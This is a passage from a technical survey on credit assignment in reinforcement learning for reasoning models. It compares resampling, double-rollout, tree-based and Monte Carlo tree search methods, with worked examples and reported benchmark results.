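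Suppose that step 2 of the example has ten tokens and each contributes +0.025. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 28 continuations on each side for the whole step, but about 2,900 on each side for a single token. There are also ten times as many places to sample from, so the total number of continuations is roughly 1,000 times as high. In general, if the credit for a step spreads evenly over $m$ tokens, estimating it per token multiplies the number of continuations by $m^2$ for each estimate and $m^3$ for the whole response.

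Credit can also be concentrated in one or two tokens, as He and Li acknowledge. If the minus sign in step 3 is lost at a single token, that token has almost the entire advantage of −0.50. Detecting it takes no more continuations than detecting the step, but one would have to know which token to test. SPO's cutpoints are a guess at where such tokens are, based on probabilities that the policy has already computed.

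He and Li add that credit for single tokens depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A word such as "indivisible" may be one token or several, and the split changes the credit of each piece but not their sum. But the same is true of steps, because dividing the text into different steps also changes the individual credits and preserves the total. Step boundaries are also hard to identify reliably, so He and Li asked models to write numbered step headings. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 99.6% of its responses and Gemma-4-E2B-it in 75.4%.

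Their measurements show that even whole steps can have small effects. They sampled 30,000 non-final steps from Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to mathematics problems and estimated the value before and after each step from 128 continuations. The average advantage was +0.032 in correct solutions and −0.021 in incorrect ones. Larger positive and negative effects partly cancel in these averages, since about a third of the steps in correct solutions had a negative estimated advantage and 30% of those in incorrect solutions had a positive one. Some of these signs are wrong because the standard error of an estimated advantage can reach 0.06 with 128 continuations. With the nine continuations used in VinePPO or SPO, it can reach 0.24, which makes a single estimate too imprecise to reveal much about a typical step.

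Training doesn't need an accurate estimate for every step, though, because it averages over thousands of them. He and Li tested how little compute they could use to estimate the average advantage over many steps. Two continuations at each of 500 steps came slightly closer to the full result than four at each of 250 steps, with typical errors of 0.0133 and 0.0146 for steps in correct solutions. They were tracking an average during training, not testing the training signal itself, but their result is consistent with VinePPO's gain from a single continuation. Token-level credit takes a lot of compute when the goal is to learn what a particular token did, but less when a useful gradient is enough.

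### One cut near the end of a long trace

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA (October 2026) consider VinePPO and SPO too computationally demanding for current reasoning models, and note that SPO's experiments stopped at 4,000 tokens. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, they propose a way of resampling that takes much less compute. They cut each trace once, after 90% of its tokens, and sample eight continuations. The average reward of these continuations replaces the reward of the original solution, and GRPO proceeds as usual. If each continuation is a tenth as long as the trace, the eight together add 80% to the tokens sampled. With some extra tokens for writing out the answer, the method roughly doubles the compute used for sampling.

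Researchers resample because a final answer can be a poor guide to the reasoning before it. A model may guess correctly at the end of an inconclusive trace, or reason well and then state a wrong answer. To see how often this happens, Qian and colleagues took traces by two 30-billion-parameter models, removed the last tenth and had the models finish them again. When the original was a short, correct solution to a hard problem, as few as 74% of the new endings were correct on average. Many incorrect solutions also led to correct answers when the model wrote a new ending. Both mismatches were larger for shorter traces. This matters when developers reward brevity, because a short correct answer to a hard problem is more likely to be lucky.

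If the cut fell after step 3 of the running example, the failed solution would get a reward of about 0.25 instead of 0, but the helpful substitution and the lost minus sign would still get the same advantage. Double-rollout training therefore makes the reward for a solution less dependent on luck at the end, but it doesn't distinguish between steps.

The new reward also contains no information about the original ending, since the continuations replace it. Without a correction, training would on average neither reinforce nor discourage anything in the last tenth of the trace. Qian and colleagues partly correct for this by swapping any solution that has a wrong answer but a positive advantage for one of its correct continuations, so that the policy learns from a good ending. They leave right answers with low rewards as they are, to discourage guessing.

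They compared the method with GRPO on 16 solutions per problem and with a version of GRPO that used 128, which cost eight times as much per training step. Averaged over the AIME problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the accuracies after training on a public set of mathematics problems were:

| Method | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.3% | 87.8% |
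| GRPO, 16 solutions | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| GRPO, 128 solutions | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| Double rollout | 93.8% | 91.4% |

Nemotron's accuracy on the 2026 problems was 95.4%, compared with 91.5% after ordinary GRPO. The results on programming tasks were mixed. Double-rollout training had the highest accuracy with both models on one version of the LiveCodeBench tests, but on a later version GRPO was slightly ahead with Nemotron (70.9% to 70.7%) and the larger GRPO run was ahead with Qwen (74.1% to 72.1%). The reported scores for every method come from the checkpoint with the best total on the test problems themselves, which inflates all of them. A yearly AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of three points is about one problem.

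The position of the cut mattered more than the number of continuations. Cutting at 50% or 75% worked nearly as well as 90% but took more computation. Cutting within the first quarter made Nemotron worse than before training. When so little of the trace is kept, the estimate mostly reflects how hard the problem is, and differences between the estimates for solutions to the same problem are largely noise. At 99%, the trace often already contains the answer, so the continuations add little. Two continuations were enough to raise the average from GRPO's 90.8% to 92.9%.

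It is unclear why the method helps as much as it does. For tokens before the cut, the new reward has the same average as the old one, only with less noise, and GRPO with 128 solutions also reduced noise without a comparable benefit. Replacing wrong endings with right ones may account for part of the gain. Qian and colleagues report that this helps but give no separate figures.

### Noise from replaying a prefix

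Resampling assumes that feeding a prefix back to the model restores the state in which it originally chose the next token. On ordinary software, this is only approximately true. While a model writes, the inference engine (the program that runs it) caches intermediate results for every token. When the engine receives the same text as a new prompt, it recomputes them, often in a different order and alongside different requests. Computers round the results of additions, so a different order gives slightly different probabilities. Occasionally this changes which token the model picks, and therefore the rest of the continuation.

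*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, June 2026) measured the consequences for credit estimates. The experiments used three models, one trained with GRPO, on GSM8K problems and concentrated on tokens where the model had a close second choice. For each of these tokens, Matteson sampled several continuations from the original token and several from the runner-up, and took the difference in success rates as the token's credit.

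Each estimate was made three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored cache and once from a re-fed prefix. Comparing the two cached runs shows how much estimates vary when the procedure stays the same. In the main setting, with four continuations for each of the two tokens, the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) differed between the two cached runs in 15.1% of cases, and between the first cached run and the re-fed run in 33.8%. Across six settings, re-feeding changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the cached run did. Under a stricter rule for which tokens to count, the difference was 7 to 21 points.

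Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Reversals of sign were rare, at 0.5 to 6.2% after re-feeding and 0 to 5.9% after exact repetition. The average change in credit was −0.011, indistinguishable from zero. The changes therefore have little effect on averages over many tokens, or on a training method like VinePPO, whose estimates already contain much larger random errors from sampling.

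Picking out individual tokens is more fragile. Some researchers look for critical tokens, whose replacement changes the outcome, and train on those alone. Matteson selected all tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5, and measured the overlap between two runs as the number of tokens selected in both divided by the number selected in either. The overlap between the re-fed and the exact run was 0.34 to 0.90, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.63 to 0.96 between the two exact runs. With few continuations, many tokens lie close to the threshold, and a single changed outcome moves them across it. The overlap between the re-fed and the exact run was 0.68 with four continuations and 0.90 with 16.

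One existing remedy is batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else the engine is processing. With the kernels switched on, all three runs gave identical results for all 395 tokens tested, which also confirms that rounding caused the disagreements. Matteson tested the kernels in one setting, and the whole study covers one engine and one set of easy problems. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, a possible alternative, but recommends the kernels first. The kernels make an estimate repeatable but not more accurate. With four continuations on either side, the standard error can still be as high as 0.35, and an exact replay reproduces the same error.

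## Comparing branches in a tree of solutions

Tree methods, such as SPO's version for longer traces, also train on the continuations that VinePPO discards after counting the successes. The policy generates solutions that share a beginning and then diverge, and a program grades each finished solution.

### How a tree turns outcomes into credit

In a tree of solutions, the prompt is the root and each finished solution is a leaf. At a fork, several branches continue from the same prefix. The value of a branch is the average reward of the leaves below it.

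Solutions that share a beginning take fewer tokens to generate than separate ones. In *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes six complete solutions to a problem. The method picks two forking points in each, and the policy writes two new endings from each point, for a total of 30 solutions. The forking points lie fairly evenly along the text, so a new ending is on average about half as long as a solution. The 24 endings should therefore take as many tokens as 12 solutions, and the whole tree as many as 18. The measured total was 22,268 tokens, 12% more than for 16 separate solutions.

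Suppose a tree has one fork with two branches, and the policy finishes each branch four times. Three of the four solutions on the left branch are correct, and one of the four on the right is. The branches therefore have values of 0.75 and 0.25, and the value before the fork is 0.50, the average over all eight leaves. The left branch raised the chance of success by 0.25, and the right branch lowered it by the same amount. With so few leaves, the difference of 0.50 between the branches has a standard error of about 0.31.

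TreeRL gives the tokens of a branch the advantage

$$A = \frac{(V - V_{\text{tree}}) + (V - V_{\text{parent}})}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $V$ is the value of the branch, $V_{\text{tree}}$ the average reward of all solutions to the problem, $V_{\text{parent}}$ the value just before the branch, and $n$ the number of leaves below it. For the left branch this is (0.25 + 0.25) / √4 = +0.25, and for the right branch −0.25. The results match the plain differences only because dividing by √4 happens to undo the doubling. Each ending is a branch with a single leaf and gets its own credit. A right ending on the left gets (1 − 0.50) + (1 − 0.75) = +0.75, and a wrong one gets −1.25.

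*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a later paper on choosing forking points, uses the average value of the sibling branches in place of $V_{\text{parent}}$. The two values are equal when all siblings have the same number of leaves.

The comparison with the parent is the advantage in the sense used so far. The comparison with the whole tree measures how good the prospects are after a step, whatever they were before it. If the tree were large enough to give exact values, the steps of the failed four-step solution would get the following credit, before the division by √n:

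| Step | Value after | Minus parent | Minus tree mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |

Step 3 did twice as much damage as step 4, but the sum gives them the same penalty. The two terms can also cancel. A step that partly repairs a mistake, raising the value from 0.10 to 0.30, gets +0.20 against its parent and −0.20 against a tree mean of 0.50. For branches sampled from the policy, subtracting the tree mean adds noise but no bias, as with GRPO's baseline.

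### What each method compares

Hou and colleagues compared TreeRL with ordinary training on 16 independent solutions. With Qwen-2.5-14B, average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks was 44.5% for TreeRL and 41.6% for ordinary training. With GLM4-9B, it was 29.3% and 27.2%. Without the comparison with the parent, the larger model's average fell by 1.3 points. But TreeRL also had 30 solutions to train on instead of 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30, the average fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of ordinary training. The gain therefore seems to depend on getting more training text out of each sampled token, and not only on credit for branches. The extra solutions make each update take more compute, and growing the tree in two rounds makes sampling about twice as slow.

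Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRPO*, compare each branch only with its siblings. The policy writes eight branches of up to 384 tokens, then eight continuations of each, and then eight more. The advantage of a branch is

$$A = \frac{V - \mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where μ is the average value of the siblings. GRPO's standard deviation would be misleading here. Siblings with values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 would get the same ±1 as siblings with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, although the differences between them are trivial. With the new divisor they get ±0.04 and ±2. TreeRPO also drops any group of siblings whose values differ by no more than 0.1.

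With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TreeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.9 points on four mathematics benchmarks, and its responses were 18.1% shorter. But TreeRPO could sample far more tokens. A full tree has 512 leaves and up to 224,000 tokens, while GRPO sampled eight solutions of at most 1,152 tokens each, or about 9,200 in total.

A tree can also come free of charge. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, take the independent solutions that GRPO samples anyway and look for identical beginnings. Their procedure, Prefix-to-Tree, merges the shared beginnings into a tree and gives each prefix the average reward of the solutions that pass through it. Their training method, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to GRPO's usual advantage:

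$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The value changes only at tokens where solutions diverge, so everywhere else TEMPO is the same as GRPO. In the example with one fork, the first token of the left branch gets +1.5 in the three correct solutions and −0.5 in the incorrect one, for an average of +1.0, compared with +0.5 under GRPO. On average, the added term pushes in the same direction as GRPO, so its main effect is to give more weight to tokens where solutions diverge.

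TEMPO and GRPO both used six solutions per problem. On MATH, TEMPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 82.4% to 87.0% with Qwen3-1.7B and from 87.6% to 91.0% with Qwen3-4B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the gains were about three points. But when Tran and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment on the smaller model with groups of three, five, seven and nine solutions, TEMPO led by only 0.5 to 2 points. They don't explain why the lead was smaller.

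In *TreeAdv*, Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) sample 16 solutions in four trees and calculate GRPO's advantage for each solution. A token that several solutions share gets the average of their advantages, which in effect compares its branch with the whole group. TreeAdv beat GRPO by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 points over ten benchmarks, depending on the model, and its answers were usually shorter. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode went from 60.6% to 62.0%, while its answers shrank from 15,693 to 12,073 tokens. For every method, Cao and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the benchmarks.

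| Method | A branch's value is compared with | Solutions per problem | Baseline's solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | its parent and the whole tree | 30 | 16 | 2.1 and 2.9 |
| TreeRPO | its siblings | up to 512 | 8 | 2.9 |
| TEMPO | its parent, on top of GRPO's advantage | 6 | 6 | 3.4 and 4.6 (MATH) |
| TreeAdv | the whole group | 16 | 16 | 0.7 to 3.1 |

These gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't rank the methods. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, provide a more even comparison, in which every method generated about the same number of tokens per problem. On five sets of mathematics problems, the averages were:

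| Method | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| TreeRL | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| AttnRL | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| DATPO | 22.4% | 31.3% |

AttnRL uses attention to choose where to branch. DATPO, Yu and colleagues' own method, grows larger trees for harder problems and rewards sibling branches that differ in meaning. With equal compute, TreeRL beat GRPO by 1.0 point on one model and 0.2 on the other. But TreeRL solved fewer problems at least once in many attempts (46.1% and 56.7%, compared with GRPO's 48.2% and 58.3%), so its trees didn't broaden the range of problems the model could solve. DATPO solved 54.9% and 60.4% at least once.

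### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

TEMPO finds trees in ordinary samples. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO itself already rewards steps wherever solutions in a group share a prefix. If four solutions begin with the same tokens, the policy gave those tokens the same probabilities in all four, so the gradients for them are identical. Training weights each gradient by its solution's advantage and adds the results, so four separate advantages have the same effect as their average applied four times.

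In the example with one fork, GRPO gives +1 to the three correct solutions on the left and −1 to the incorrect one. All four contain the tokens of the left branch, so those tokens get +0.5 on average. This equals the value of the branch minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation, or (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50. The tokens of the right branch get −0.5 on average. A method that explicitly rewarded branches by comparing them with the whole group would produce the same update.

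The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group, as in many current implementations, rather than first within each solution, as in the original GRPO. It also assumes that training takes only one update per batch, so that GRPO's limit on changes in probability has no effect.

This is consistent with GRPO giving every step in a solution the same credit, because the differences between steps appear only when training sums over the solutions in the group. The helpful substitution in the four-step example gets a positive signal on average for the same reason, and Sullivan and Koller show that some of this averaging happens within a single group.

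How much step-level credit GRPO assigns depends on how far the solutions overlap. Once a solution diverges from all the others, its hidden step reward is its own final reward, and the rest of its tokens get uniform credit. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and found some tree structure in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions, though two solutions need to share only one token more than the whole group does to count. More informatively, the share of tokens in overlapping prefixes rose sharply as training progressed and the policy became more predictable. Even where solutions overlap, GRPO compares a step with the group mean, so its hidden credit for the four-step example follows the "minus tree mean" column of the table above, where step 4 looks worse than step 3.

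The theorem also applies to TreeAdv, which uses this same average as the credit for a shared token. TreeAdv and GRPO produce the same gradient when given the same tree, unless the limit on probability changes takes effect. So TreeAdv's gains must come mostly from how it samples the solutions.

Training adds up the contributions of all solutions, so a prefix shared by four solutions counts four times. Sullivan and Koller regard this as a flaw. In their example, six solutions have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share a prefix. These three average 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so GRPO lowers the probability of that prefix three times over, even though the best solution starts with it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the loss for each token by the number of solutions that share it.

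The comparison between λ-GRPO and GRPO used two small models, each trained with and without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. λ-GRPO did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on individual benchmarks, and its average was higher in three of the four settings. The largest gain, from 48.4% to 55.8%, came in a setting where GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training (51.8%). Some of the test sets are small, with standard errors of 6 to 9 points.

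Whether repeated counting is an error depends on how the tree was built. If four of eight independent solutions start the same way, the policy starts that way often, and an update meant to raise average reward should count that beginning four times. Dividing by four gives rare beginnings more weight than their frequency warrants, which may help exploration but changes the objective. In a deliberately forked tree, however, the policy chose the beginning once, and several solutions share it only because the algorithm forked there. Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, warn that such trees can give rare beginnings too much weight, and they correct for how often the policy reaches each one.

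TreeRL's division by √n partly corrects for counting shared branches repeatedly. A branch in four solutions counts twice as much as a branch in one, instead of four times as much. Without the division, TreeRL's average accuracy fell by 1.9 points. DATPO counts each stretch of text once.

### Where to branch

A tree with few forks gives useful credit only if the forks come before steps that can change the outcome. If the outcome is already settled at a fork, all branches end the same way. If the fork comes before an unimportant step, differences between the branches are mostly due to chance.

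TreeRL forks at the tokens to which the policy gave the lowest probability. Hou and colleagues call this entropy, but strictly, entropy measures the uncertainty over all possible next tokens. TreeAdv uses entropy in the strict sense. Words such as "Since", "But" and "wait" are common forking points. On 500 competition problems, TreeRL's trees contained at least one right answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 54.8% for trees of the same shape with random forks and 52.4% for 16 independent solutions.

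Uncertain tokens tend to cluster, however, and then most of the forks explore the same short passage. Yu and colleagues therefore average the entropy over each sentence and fork at the beginning of the most uncertain ones. They tested this against four other rules. One of them, taken from AttnRL, forks at the steps that receive the most attention, meaning those the model draws on most heavily while writing the rest. The first column of results shows how often a tree contained a right answer under a fixed budget, and the second shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems after training with each rule:

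| Forking points | Right answer in the tree | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 61.5% |
| Equally spaced | 13.3% | 61.1% |
| Most attention | 14.7% | 62.1% |
| Most uncertain tokens | 12.0% | 61.3% |
| Most uncertain sentences | 17.3% | 63.5% |

Uncertain sentences came first in both tests. Among the other four rules, accuracy after training differed by only one point, and random forks did slightly better than uncertain tokens.

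Uncertainty also has a more basic weakness: it can reflect a choice of wording that doesn't affect the result. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a line with "So" or "Thus", and its chance of success is the same either way. Branching there yields no information. At another point, the model chooses one method 90% of the time, with a 0.75 chance of success, and otherwise a second method with a 0.25 chance. The entropy there is about half as high, but the choice affects the chance of success.

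*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, by researchers at Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, looks for changes in the answer the model expects. After the policy has finished a solution, the method goes back to as many as 16 line breaks. At each it appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the probabilities for the next token. It then compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ at neighboring line breaks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

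$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and log 2 if they have nothing in common. The fork goes just before the step with the largest change, so that the new branches replace that step. A second version of the method reads the model's intermediate layers to see how strongly each one already favors the answer that the solution finally gave.

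The probe adds about 1% to the computation of a training step in mathematics and less than 5% in programming. Its readings only determine where to fork. Credit still comes from graded solutions, so a misleading reading wastes a fork but does not distort the reward. Readings can mislead because the probe makes the model answer immediately. A reasoning step that sets up the right approach may greatly improve the model's chance of solving the problem without changing its immediate guess.

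The first test of the forking rules used success rates estimated from 16 continuations at each of up to 128 points along a solution. Each rule selected ten points, and the error measured how far straight lines between those points strayed from the full curve of success rates. A rule based on the expected answer had the lowest error for all four models on both sets of questions, though sometimes narrowly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the lowest average error was 5.94, compared with 6.04 for a language model that rated the importance of each step.

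For the training experiments, the policy wrote four solutions to each problem and two new endings for each from a single fork. Only the position of the fork varied. The accuracies, averaged over three benchmarks in mathematics and three difficulty levels in programming, were:

| Fork at | OLMo-3-7B, math | Nemotron-9B, math | Qwen3-4B, math | OLMo-3-7B, code | Nemotron-9B, code | Qwen3-4B, code |
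|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 19.5% | 40.9% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 64.5% | 31.8% |
| Least probable step | 20.7% | 40.0% | 28.7% | 29.0% | 62.9% | 31.7% |
| Change in expected answer | 23.3% | 45.1% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 64.0% | 32.2% |
| Change in inner layers | 22.2% | 45.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% | 62.8% | 31.4% |

Following the expected answer helped considerably in three of the six columns and made little difference in the others. On balance, forking at improbable steps was no better than forking in the middle. Every figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. This favors all the rules, but it makes small differences between them hard to trust.

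Khomich and colleagues start from the gradient. At a given prefix, let $Q(a)$ be the chance of success after the policy writes $a$, $\sigma^2(a)$ the variance of the outcome after $a$, and $\psi(a)$ the gradient of the log-probability of $a$. Apart from a factor for how often the policy reaches the prefix, the variance of a gradient estimate from one sample is

$$\text{Var}\big[\psi(a)\,Q(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\psi(a)\rVert^2\,\sigma^2(a)\big]$$

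Sampling more branches reduces the first part, which comes from the choice of $a$. Completing each branch more times reduces the second, which comes from randomness after that choice. Entropy, which is not in the formula, matters only because a policy that is certain of its next token has no alternatives to compare.

From this they derive how to divide a budget. Each branch should get a number of continuations proportional to

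$$\frac{w\,\lVert\psi\rVert\,\sigma}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the branch in training and $c$ the cost of a continuation. A branch with a value of 0.5 (σ = 0.5) should get about 1.7 times as many continuations as one with a value of 0.9 (σ = 0.3), and a branch whose continuations are four times as long should get half as many. New forks go where the first part of the variance is largest relative to cost. Their method, EPIG-Tree, uses entropy to propose candidates and a few trial branches to estimate the rest.

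EPIG-Tree's gradient estimates had smaller errors than those from entropy or uniform branching in 9 of 13 simulated control tasks, where a program can copy a state exactly. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, a model with 1.7 billion parameters won 85.0% of its games after training with EPIG-Tree, 82.5% with TreeRL's branching rule, 80.5% with uniform branching and 79.0% with GRPO, averaged over two runs.

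The evidence is weaker in mathematics. On a small selection of MATH problems, EPIG-Tree reached 38.2% and GRPO 20.6%, but on a harder version of GSM8K, TreeRL's rule did best, with 82.8% to EPIG-Tree's 78.1%. Khomich and colleagues attribute the differences between branching rules to chance, since they ran each only once. Fixing a programming error made more difference than the choice of rule. Their code had applied the advantage to a short window of tokens that left out the answer, and correcting this raised EPIG-Tree's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.7% to 78.1%. Similarly, in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, replacing the adapted update rule with standard GRPO lowered accuracy from 23.3% to 15.2%, a larger effect than that of any forking rule.

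### When branches are a poor comparison

Even a well-placed fork gives no local credit if all its branches succeed or all fail. With three solutions per fork, as in the experiments in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, this happens 25% of the time when the value before the fork is 0.5 and 73% of the time when it is 0.9. TreeRL's comparison with the whole tree still gives such branches some credit, but GRPO would have given them the same credit.

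Training makes the problem worse as the policy becomes more consistent. New branches from Qwen3-4B reached the same final answer about 5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 63% of the time after it. The probe could still distinguish good forking points from bad ones. Branches from the third of line breaks with the largest changes in expected answer disagreed 55% of the time, compared with 24% for the third with the smallest. But there was much less disagreement left to learn from, which may be why the choice of forking point hardly mattered for this model.

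Leaves under one prefix are also correlated, because an early mistake carries over to every ending that forks off after it. Sharing a prefix makes siblings easier to compare, since they all start from the same position, but it makes the average over the tree less reliable. Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of leaves per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. TreeRL's 30 leaves form six clusters of five, so at a correlation of 0.5 they would estimate the problem's difficulty only as well as 10 independent solutions.

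Cao and colleagues tested this trade-off by dividing 16 solutions among one, two or four trees. With Qwen3-8B-Base, four trees gave the best final accuracy, and accuracy with a single tree stopped improving early. With the instruction-tuned version, a single tree did best. They suggest that training a base model still requires finding good ways to begin a solution, while a tuned model benefits more from close comparisons.

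A subtler problem is that choosing where to fork based on a branch's text can bias the value estimates. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of writing a token that lowers its chance of success to 0.25, and otherwise has a 0.75 chance of success. The true value before this token is 0.725. If the policy writes the token, a rule that forks at improbable tokens is likely to fork there. Two new branches will usually avoid the mistake, so the expected average over the three branches is about 0.57. This underestimates the value of the prefix, and the steps before the fork are partly penalized for a mistake the policy rarely makes. If the improbable token had instead raised the chance of success, the tree would have overestimated the prefix's value.

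Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, study this selection bias in search agents, models that look up documents to answer questions. They model a branch's outcome as a linear function of its selection score. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ branches then shifts the expected outcome by $b$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables, where $b$ is the change in outcome per standard deviation of the score. The shift is upward only when higher scores go with success. For 16 candidates, the expected maximum is about 1.77, so if $b$ is −0.05, the chosen branch's chance of success is about 0.09 lower than that of a freshly sampled one.

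SIPO subtracts the estimated shift $b$ from the value of each selected branch before passing the values up the tree. It estimates $b$ from all candidates in the previous batch, including those it did not select, because using only the selected ones would bias the estimate. It also samples several fresh branches at each fork, which are comparable with one another because none of them influenced the choice of forking point. As a check, Fu and colleagues compared branches early in training and found a gap between selected and fresh branches, but almost none between pairs of fresh ones.

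With Qwen3-8B, SIPO's accuracy was 1.31 percentage points higher than that of the tree method it builds on for questions that required combining several documents, and 1.07 points higher for questions that didn't. SIPO also rescales the scores used to choose where to fork, so the correction may account for only part of the improvement. Equally spaced forks avoid the bias altogether because their positions don't depend on what the policy wrote.

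## Search that produces training data

Most of the trees in the previous section grow by fixed rules, whereas a search uses the results so far to choose where to extend the tree next. By making more attempts from promising beginnings, it can find solutions the policy would rarely write in ordinary sampling. Training can then teach the policy to write them without the search.

### Monte Carlo tree search on text

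Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the search method used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games. For text, a prefix replaces the board position and a reasoning step replaces the move.

The search builds its tree over many rounds, each with four stages. It first selects a prefix to extend by starting at the prompt and moving to the highest-scoring next step until it reaches a prefix without branches. It then expands that prefix by sampling several possible next steps from the policy. Next it evaluates a new step, for example by having the policy finish the solution and checking the answer. Finally it backs up the result by updating the visit count and average result of every step on the way back to the prompt.

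Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, score a step $a$ after the prefix $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the step's average result so far, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the visit counts for the prefix and the step, and $p$ is the policy's probability for the step, adjusted for the step's length. The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant $c$, for steps that the search has rarely tried.

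Suppose a model has restated a problem and the search has tried two ways to go on, which the policy finds equally likely. After ten visits, with $c = 1$, the scores might be:

| Next step | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a variable | 8 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Multiply everything out | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

The search picks the second step, although it has done worse so far, because two visits provide little evidence. This time the policy reaches a wrong answer. Backing up the failure lowers the step's average from 1/2 to 1/3 and the average of the prefix before it from 7/10 to 7/11. The step's score drops to 0.75, so the search returns to the substitution in the next round.

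The average that a search assigns to a prefix differs from the value defined earlier. With the numbers in the table, a policy that chose each step half the time would succeed in 62.5% of its attempts. The search visited the better step more often, so its average is 70%, which measures how well the policy does with the search's help. Training on the tree is meant to close this gap, after which the next search can start from a stronger policy.

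Evaluating every new step by finishing the solution takes a lot of compute. In an example in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), one tree for one problem took up to 20 million tokens and half an hour, and cost about 100 dollars. Other searches use less compute by evaluating partial solutions with a trained value model or with the policy itself.

### Best paths as examples to imitate

The simplest use of a finished tree is to train the policy to reproduce its correct solutions. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) do this over several rounds. A value model guides the search, so not every branch has to run to the end. Afterwards they discard the unfinished branches, check the remaining answers and fine-tune the policy on the correct solutions. The tree also provides new training labels for the value model, and the next search uses both updated models.

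The labels treat a step as correct if the tree contains a right answer somewhere below it. The label of a prefix starts at 0 and changes with each step by

$$v_k - v_{k-1} = \pm\frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}$$

with a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for a wrong one. The number $m_k$ counts the steps still needed to reach a right answer, and a wrong step leaves it unchanged. Suppose that in the running four-step example the search finds a right answer two steps after the helpful substitution. The label is then 0.25 after the first step and 0.50 after the second, and losing the minus sign lowers it to 0.33. Restating the problem earns as much as the substitution, because the label measures progress along a path known to work and not a change in the chance of success.

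In 2024, two rounds of this training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 20.76% to 34.28%. Most of the gain did not depend on search. ReST-EM, which trains on correct solutions from ordinary sampling, reached 33.52%, and the original model reached 30.00% with a few worked examples in its prompt. The other two models scored lower on MATH after training (Mistral-7B fell from 29.34% to 24.40%), though their averages over three benchmarks rose.

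*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used search on a much larger scale, generating millions of solutions to 747,000 problems over four rounds. Each step consists of a written explanation and Python code (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025), and running the code filters out steps that fail to execute. This helps check calculations, but code can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. Alongside the policy, Guan and colleagues train a model that learns which steps are preferable instead of predicting an exact score for each.

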